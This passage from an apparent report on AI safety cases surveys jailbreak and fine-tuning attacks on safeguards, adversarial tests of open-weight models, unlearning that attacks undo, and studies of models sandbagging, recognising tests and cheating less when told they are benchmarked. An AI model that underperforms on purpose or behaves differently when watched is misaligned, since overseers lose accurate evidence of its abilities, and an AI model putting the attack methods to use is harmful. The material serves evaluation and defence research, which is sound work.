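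The choice of one month is arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed the unrestricted model allows. Their remaining work still takes time, so successes increase gradually. With the example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass T, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time.

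This depends on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave fast threats to future work. That gap is serious for hacking, because AISI's experts often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and someone who uses a model to exploit software flaws may not need months afterwards to cause harm. The method fits biological weapons better, because a novice may still have months of work to do after the jailbreak.

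The developer must also be able to restrict access, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. The 2025 case covers only models that stay on the developer's servers.

### Accidents and opponents

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, contrasted safety engineering, which deals with accidents, with security engineering, which deals with opponents who adapt. At the level crossing, a power cut will rarely coincide with a flat battery, and an engineer can estimate how rarely. A saboteur would wait until the battery was flat and then cut the power. A method that works for accidents may therefore badly underestimate the risk from attackers.

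Parts of the uplift model treat attacks like accidents. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year and independent of one another. The simulation allows for a public universal jailbreak that would raise everyone's chance of success at once, but it assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. News of the jailbreak could easily attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

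Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Their red team also adapts to the defence and continues after release. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper is stricter about control arguments, requiring the developer to assume that some users and models pursue the best strategy available to them.

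Developers can put security evidence into a safety case, but they can't use past failure rates to predict future ones as older industries do. A log of 50,000 railway barrier closures is good evidence about the next thousand, because nobody is looking for new ways to make the barriers fail. A log of failed jailbreaks is much weaker evidence about next year, when attackers will have new methods. For this reason, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the 2025 case, describes a safety case as an ongoing process.

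### Measured curves and guessed ones

The red team measures only one of the uplift model's inputs, the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and the developer has to extrapolate even that. Tests of the unrestricted model help experts estimate how much it would speed up an attacker. The experts supply the other inputs from judgement: how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a successful attack would do, and how likely one would be without AI.

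It's hard to see how anyone could measure attackers' persistence, because researchers can't recruit a representative sample of would-be mass murderers and observe when they give up. The example case lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for several sub-claims, including the claim that the uplift model doesn't understate the risk.

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer can allow for the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

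Their defence works well when a developer compares two sets of safeguards. In the invented example, 20 weeks of evasion is better than 10 at every give-up rate in the table, so the developer can tell that the new classifiers help without knowing the rate. The defence is much weaker when the developer compares a single estimate with T. The harm remaining after the improvement could be $20 million or $124 million, depending on the give-up rate, which nobody has measured. If the developer published its inputs, outsiders could at least see which guess the release decision depended on.

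### Skilled groups and richer novices

The 2025 case excludes skilled groups from its risk figure. One of its main sub-claims is that the model can add risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm, and the evidence for this is experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. If the model could also help a well-funded team that included a virologist, the sub-claim would be false and the figure would leave out the risk added by helping that team.

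The developer would then need a further argument about a different attacker, and it would struggle to find a suitable red team. Although it can hire people who are better than novices at breaking safeguards, it can't easily hire people who are better than a hostile intelligence service. Clymer and colleagues offer their case as one example, and AISI expects that other developers may need different threat models or stricter thresholds. That is fair, but the risk figure from such a case covers only novices.

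A novice with $30,000 can also do more than the word "novice" suggests. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost at least $14,200, less than half of that budget. The leaderboard result alone therefore can't show that this novice would fail.

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place also needs better evidence. The example case supports it with the developer's own policies and a statement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but someone who stole the weights could remove them.

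### How confident to be in the argument

A developer can calculate a low risk and still have made a mistake in the argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to explain the difference between the level of risk and confidence in the argument for it. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow and such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, listeners should be 95% confident in the forecast. Similarly, a developer might claim that the risk of a catastrophe is at most 0.1% and be 95% confident in the argument for that figure.

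The chance that the argument is wrong adds to the stated risk, as it does for a proof that relies on a world model, so the case by itself supports an overall limit no lower than about 5.1%.

Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can choose between a strong claim that is hard to be confident in and a weaker one that is easier to support. For example, a developer could claim that "the system does not pose any cyber risk", or only that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. Developers face the same choice between an absolute claim and an attacker-relative one.

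Confidence also falls quickly as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues studied a seven-part fragment of a safety case arguing that a model lacked dangerous hacking ability. All seven parts had to hold, so a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 48%. The 2025 misuse case has eleven sub-claims at the lowest level, so by the same arithmetic, 99% confidence in each would give about 90% overall.

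This calculation assumes that the doubts are independent and that one failure invalidates the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it. Two arguments that each deserve 80% confidence would together give 96% if their weaknesses were unrelated. In practice the weaknesses will often be related, because the same experts may have supplied the inputs to both arguments.

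Somebody also has to estimate how much confidence each part deserves. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models as the panel in a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements. Other people could then repeat the exercise and check the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar text may overlook the same things.

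Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could still improve a safety case by exposing its weak points. They also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper recommends that regulators and companies review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the AI system were on trial. A critic arguing the risk case will probably find more weak points than a panel asked for percentages.

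### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026, starting with model training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

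Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which an AI model acts against its developer's intentions. The opponent here is mainly the AI model rather than a novice with $30,000, so the uplift model would need major changes to apply. For example, experts on terrorism can't estimate how long a misaligned AI model will persist.

Under OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk, the company may stop training a model or withhold it from release if the evidence at a safety review falls short of its standard, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

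How much these reviews restrict OpenAI depends on the standard. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required that the risks from highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized" before release, and let the company's leadership approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations. It did not specify a level of assurance, which is the omission Stein-Perlman criticised. If OpenAI published a threshold like T and the inputs behind the estimate, the outside organisations now assessing its safeguards could check the calculation and dispute the inputs that were guesses.

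## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer who can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability doesn't need to estimate how long attackers persist or how often safeguards fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) summarises the inability argument as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". This sounds absolute because it mentions no attacker or budget, but the evidence for it is that particular testers, with particular tools and a limited number of weeks, tried to get the model to do X and failed. Someone who puts more effort into elicitation may succeed.

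### Succeeding if it tried

Failing a test doesn't always show that a model lacks the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is bad. He could also get every vase right without having the ability, if he had memorised the answers for those vases.

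On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. The conditions include the prompt and any software around the model. A model counts as trying to do X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its answer. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Testers can check whether an answer is an attempt at X by changing the question. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" may be adding, but if it still answers 57 when the 23 becomes 24, it is probably doing something else.

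A model therefore lacks an ability only if no suitable set of conditions would let it do the task. One good prompt is enough to show that a model has the ability, but failed prompts and jailbreaks can't prove that it doesn't.

Harding and Sharadin also recommend discarding answers that weren't attempts. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks and fails the other five. Under this rule, the testers count five failures instead of 100. If the tasks were a random sample, five failures would rule out only success rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence, while 100 failures would rule out rates above about 3%.

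Refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, not whether it would succeed if it tried. If training has stopped a model from ever trying, whatever the prompt, most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that their account may have the awkward implication that the model still has it. For safety purposes, that answer is more useful than the ordinary one, because anyone who obtains the weights can change whether the model tries.

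Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. Strictly, a claim about what a released model can do therefore doesn't cover the versions that attackers make from it. But if a very small amount of fine-tuning produces the ability, the original model probably had it already. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power this fine-tuning takes. A developer could use the same measure to include a budget in a claim of inability, such as "nobody can get this model to do X with less than $100,000 of fine-tuning".

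### An inability argument for hacking

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model's abilities pose no unacceptable hacking risk. The developer starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In their main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. "Cannot" here means that the model doesn't make this person as capable as the next attacker up, a cybersecurity apprentice. The claim is therefore about a particular attacker, even though it assumes no safeguards.

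The developer tests the easiest risk models first, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable but not certain, because a model that is good at spotting one rare kind of flaw might be useless to a beginner but valuable to an expert.

Nobody can run the test on a real power station, so the developer uses proxy tasks called capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of them, while non-experts solve 10% without the model and 15% with it. This supports the claim if the exercises are a good guide to what people could do to real infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and suggest that outsiders check the choice.

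Evaluators should match their elicitation effort to the attacker, as the EU's code of practice also requires. Against amateurs, limited effort may be enough. Against the most capable attackers, evaluators should give the model tools, build software that lets it work through long tasks, and fine-tune it until further work brings little improvement.

Even careful evaluators can miss something. Other people may have found better methods and kept them secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, with the threshold set below the level of ability that would be dangerous.

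Nobody can write proxy tasks for attacks that nobody has thought of, so under the template the developer has to watch for new kinds of attack after release and be ready to take the model offline. This part of the argument doesn't rely on the model lacking an ability, and it fails for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

### How large the margin should be

The UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, thinks the template gives a good argument for models with low enough abilities. But the template advises developers to become less confident as test scores approach the threshold. The tests may not reflect what the model can do in practice, the threshold may be too high, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Only a large error would matter if the score is far below the threshold, but a small one is enough if the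 score is close. Near the threshold, the developer therefore has to add an argument about safeguards, though that argument will usually still depend on some claims of inability, such as the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

Some older evidence suggests how large these errors can be. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same result. Most of the techniques had gains of more than 5, and some more than 20. For example, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3's training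 took about 20 times as much computing power.

Fine-tuning a model to use these techniques typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, so fine-tuning it this way would typically cost less than $500,000, which many more people can afford.

To see what this implies for a margin, suppose that a model's score on a hacking test rises by 8 points whenever the computing power used in training doubles, and that the threshold is 60. A technique that helped as much as a 5-fold increase in computing power would add about 19 points. A model that scored 45 would then pass the threshold, while one that scored 20 would reach only 39. Two such techniques would take the weaker model to 57 if together they matched a 25-fold increase.

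Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often specific to one kind of task, and it wasn't clear how well they would combine. But their recommendation of a "safety buffer" doesn't depend on exact figures. Somebody may well find a better way to use a model after its release, so a developer should leave room for that.

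### Abilities that testers miss

It's hard to study how often testers miss an ability, because usually nobody knows everything the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

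Fine-tuning on correct examples was very effective. One example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the researchers could judge answers but had no good examples, rewarding the model for better answers still often worked. The main worry was that a model might have abilities beyond those of anyone available to write the examples.

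In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by adding an opponent. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. A red team at AISI prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The red team gave the other three distracting habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

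After 160 hours without permission to train the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing between the two labels.

This is less of a problem for inability arguments than it sounds, because a developer making one needs to know the highest score it can get from a model, not whether the model was hiding something. Training on correct answers helps with that in either case. Training on a single correct answer to the test in question restored full performance in both underperforming models. It also improved some of the honest models, which is why the team still couldn't tell the two groups apart.

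The type of training example matters, however. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training a model on one kind of problem could unlock its ability on others. Taylor and colleagues found that this didn't work when the red team had prepared for it, and that training the models to stop refusing didn't work either. Testers may therefore need a correct answer to the kind of task they are worried about. Such an answer is easy to get for a known software flaw but may be impossible to get for a weapon that nobody has built. Outside testers also need permission to fine-tune the model.

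Ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to estimate how often such tests fail. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model trained to underperform may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal.

### Models that recognise a test

Newer models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Chinese models had almost no such awareness until recently, but *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*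 (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they had come close to US models within a few months.

One small experiment did measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an incentive to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

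OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), however, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings and restrictions in safety tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

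These studies concern honesty and caution, and none shows a model hiding an ability to hack or to help make weapons. But an argument that a model lacks an ability needs evidence that the model tried. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that a model might hold back, without any plan to deceive, if it mistakes a test of its hacking skill for a test of whether it will refuse.

The reports also weaken one existing inability argument more directly. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argued that some Gemini models very likely couldn't scheme successfully, that is, secretly pursue aims their developer didn't share, because they did badly in tests of two abilities that scheming requires: avoiding oversight and working out facts about their own situation. Recognising a test is an example of the second ability, so developers of newer models may have to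 rely more on showing that their models can't avoid oversight.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. Other developers had reported how often their open models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a little extra training brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss close to zero.

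The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

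They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both subjects.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. In simulated computer networks, which are closer to a real attack than the exercises are, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

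Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They point out that a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. So whether the model "can" solve these exercises depends on the attacker's budget and need to avoid detection.

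OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. OpenAI released the model.

The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the limit of the model's abilities. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools and didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

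Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the finding that its release added little risk. A more serious problem is that they compared gpt-oss with whatever was already available, whereas OpenAI's framework uses the tools of a fixed year as its baseline. They therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

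The assumed attacker was also limited to the methods of 2025, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep them and apply any technique invented later.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft, though it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the relevant threshold, which resembled its current one for known weapons but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the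 protections.

Anthropic applied these protections while it was still investigating whether Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It also made an inability claim of its own by saying that Opus 4 did not need the stricter protections of the next level.

The decision followed from Anthropic's rules at the time, which required the stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Under a rule that required proof of danger, that uncertainty about the model would have allowed a release with ordinary safeguards.

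Suppose that proof means 95% confidence, and that a developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its model has the dangerous ability. The developer needs extra protections if it must prove that the model lacks the ability, but not if someone else must prove that the model has it. The two rules give different answers for any probability between 5% and 95%, a range that probably includes most models near a threshold.

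The case for requiring proof of absence is that wrongly concluding a model lacks a dangerous ability can do much more harm than adding protections it doesn't need. Suppose the protections would cost $20 million a year, including the cost of wrongly blocking legitimate researchers, and would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm if the model had the ability. They would be worth the money if the chance that the model had the ability was above 2%.

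Critics can object that nobody can prove a complete absence of ability, so the rule might require protections for every model. Anthropic avoided this by asking only for a sufficient distance from the threshold, but it judged for itself what was sufficient. The rule also gives a developer a reason to test badly, because careless elicitation produces low scores that make a model look far below the threshold. So the burden of proof shifts only if the developer also has to show that its testers made a serious effort.

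The developer of an open-weight model has to meet this burden before release, because it can't rely on classifiers afterward. Anthropic was able to do so with Opus 4 while it continued testing. OpenAI's comparison showed that gpt-oss was roughly level with or behind o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold, but it didn't show how far below the threshold either model was.

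## Claims that a model has forgotten

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can try to make the model forget it, but people mean different things by forgetting. Someone who moved from Rotterdam to Texas at age six may say at forty that they have forgotten their Dutch. They may mean that they no longer speak it, that they would do no better than their neighbours in a Dutch exam, or that they would need as many lessons as their neighbours to learn it.

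A developer who says a model has forgotten something can mean that the model no longer gives the information when people ask, that it behaves as if it had never trained on that information, or that nobody can easily restore the knowledge. A model that refuses every question about a subject fits only the first meaning. A model that fits the second may still recover the knowledge quickly. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained models to imitate others that had never seen the unwanted material, and a little fine-tuning still restored the ability.

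### Exact and certified removal

The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which requires the same model that training without the data would have produced. Retraining from scratch without the data is sure to achieve this, but it can cost tens of millions of dollars for a large model.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed a standard that can be cheaper to meet. Training usually involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models, some likelier than others. Let D be the training data, x the item to remove, A the training procedure and M the removal procedure. The removal is ε-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

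e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / Pr(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The upper probability is the chance of getting a model in T by training with x and then removing it. The lower one is the chance of getting a model in T by training without x. With ε = 0 the two are equal, as they are after retraining from scratch. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, allows a small extra difference δ:

Pr(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ

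The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. Before examining the model, someone thinks it equally likely that the developer removed x from the data and that x was never there. Whatever they find, they should end up at most 52.5% confident that x was once in the data.

This guarantee holds however much computing power a tester has. Any test, including fine-tuning the model to see how fast it learns, sorts the possible models into those that pass and those that fail. T can be the set that passes, so a model that never saw x would pass almost equally often. But the guarantee applies only to testers who have no earlier copy of the model. Anyone who kept a copy from before the removal still has the removed information, so the certificate is much less useful for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

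Guo and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to get close to the right weights. They describe a simple model in which each training item has its own weight, which is exactly zero if the item was never in the data. A weight close to zero hardly affects the model's answers but still reveals that the item was there. Their removal method therefore adds random noise during training to hide whatever traces remain.

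They proved that this works for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) extends such guarantees to cases with very many variables, but still covers only a family of models closely related to linear ones.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only the data that the developer removed. Suppose a developer deletes a page that gives Maria's date of birth, but another page gives her twin brother's. A model retrained without the first page could still work out Maria's birthday. The certificate would be valid, because it guarantees only that the model is like one trained without that page.

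*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 55 target facts. Deep unlearning requires a model to lose both the target fact and enough related facts that it can't deduce the target. No method reached 80% on deep unlearning while keeping 80% accuracy on other facts. Dangerous scientific knowledge is probably even harder to isolate, since the same finding may appear in hundreds of papers and textbooks.

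### Tests of unlearning in 2024

Much of the research on making models forget dangerous knowledge uses a set of multiple-choice questions published for that purpose in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover biology, chemistry and hacking, and test knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but safe to publish. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

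Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which they later revised and named RMU. It fine-tunes a model to disrupt its internal signals when it processes text on the dangerous subject, and to preserve them for other text. An early version looked robust in a small test that used only one question from each of two subjects. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original model in under 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours.

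Forgetting has proved fragile even when the claim covers only a closed model, whose users can't change the weights. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

Attackers who had the weights did much better. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with NPO, another unlearning method, and with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

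| Protection | Score with protection | After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | After cancelling certain internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

Ten examples from outside the dangerous subject can't have taught the model much about it, yet they restored about 92% of what RMU had taken away. The attack in the last column is even stronger evidence because it didn't change the weights. RMU had blocked the knowledge, and it did worse against these two attacks than training the model to refuse.

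Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removing a fact. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the fact is gone, the weights should give no clue to which year is correct. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer,

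I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate this, they took facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five, fine-tuned the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. If the score on the fifth group rose, the model must still have held those facts. As a check, they did the same with invented birthdays the model had never seen. The model scored at most 31.2%, so the fine-tuning taught it very little about the remaining group.

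For facts from the model's main training, all three unlearning methods failed. After the attack, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same fine-tuning. This figure slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 70%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 61.6%, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original's score, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

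Two of the unlearning methods did far better on birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning, with recovery below 35%. Tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Deeb and Roger also accept that a failed attack wouldn't prove that the facts had been removed, since a model could store each fact in a different place.

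### Making relearning harder

If fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, a developer can try to make the model resist fine-tuning, a property called tamper resistance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to make them fail.

The threat model gives the attacker the weights and only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text). It assumes the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computation that went into the original training, because anyone with that much computing power could train a model without safeguards.

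TAR did well under these conditions. The TAR model's biology score was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after 26 different ones, while the RMU model's rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

An average is also the wrong summary when an attacker can pick the best method. If 22 attacks left the score at 30% and four raised it to 64%, the average would be about 35%, but an attacker could choose one that reaches 64%. Tamirisa and colleagues do report the results of each attack separately. TAR held against nearly all of them but was less reliable against fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of weights.

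Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then re-examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. By then, TAR's developers claimed it could resist 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could make either defence much less effective. These included shuffling the training examples, using different software for the same fine-tuning, adjusting the settings slightly, and rewording the template for the test questions.

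Qi and colleagues tested the RepNoise defence with the original researchers' model, code, data and settings. The original code always presented the examples in the same order. Shuffling the examples and running the attack five times was enough to make the defence fail. A real attacker can do the same and keep the best of the five models.

Because Qi and colleagues stayed within the threat models that the developers chose, their results count against the attacker-relative claims as well as the absolute one. They recommend that developers make narrower claims, and they compare these to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Unlike a safe, an open-weight model can be copied and attacked a thousand times in parallel, so its rating would need to limit the total effort as well as the time.

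*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes another weakness in defences of this kind. Simple, well-known jailbreaks, without any fine-tuning, raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences were based on the assumption that an attacker would have to teach the model something harmful, but the model often contained enough harmful knowledge already.

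*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that a small change to the weights can reverse some unlearning methods. A newer approach has made some progress by training the model against the worst such change. It reportedly matches TAR's robustness with much less computation, though matching TAR is a modest achievement given Qi and colleagues' results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the cause of this fragility as still poorly understood, and notes that even harmless fine-tuning for an unrelated task can undo unlearning.

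The choice of test still matters a lot. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that relearning attacks were much more powerful than prompt attacks. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that scores lower than RMU on biology and hacking questions in two small models and retains slightly more general knowledge. The method is better at suppressing answers, but its lower score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because RMU also scored low until someone fine-tuned the model on ten examples.

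### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can also keep the material out of the training data, so that the model has nothing to forget. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. A less strict version used a classifier, in part of the data, to keep harmless documents that the keywords would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

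The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Attackers could undo earlier defences within several hundred steps, less than a tenth as many. This is a good example of an attacker-relative claim because the attack budget is measured in steps and tokens, which other researchers can reproduce.

The budget is still small. The 300 million tokens are about one-1,800th of the original training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this attack would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One high-end AI chip could do that in roughly half a day, for perhaps a few tens of dollars. Collecting the text, which would fill around 2,500 books, may be a bigger obstacle. Computing would cost more for a larger model, but these experiments don't show how much more text an attacker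 would need.

A model that doesn't know a subject can still help with it if the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could do this with dangerous information, which a search engine might supply. Adding a second defence helped, but nothing they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

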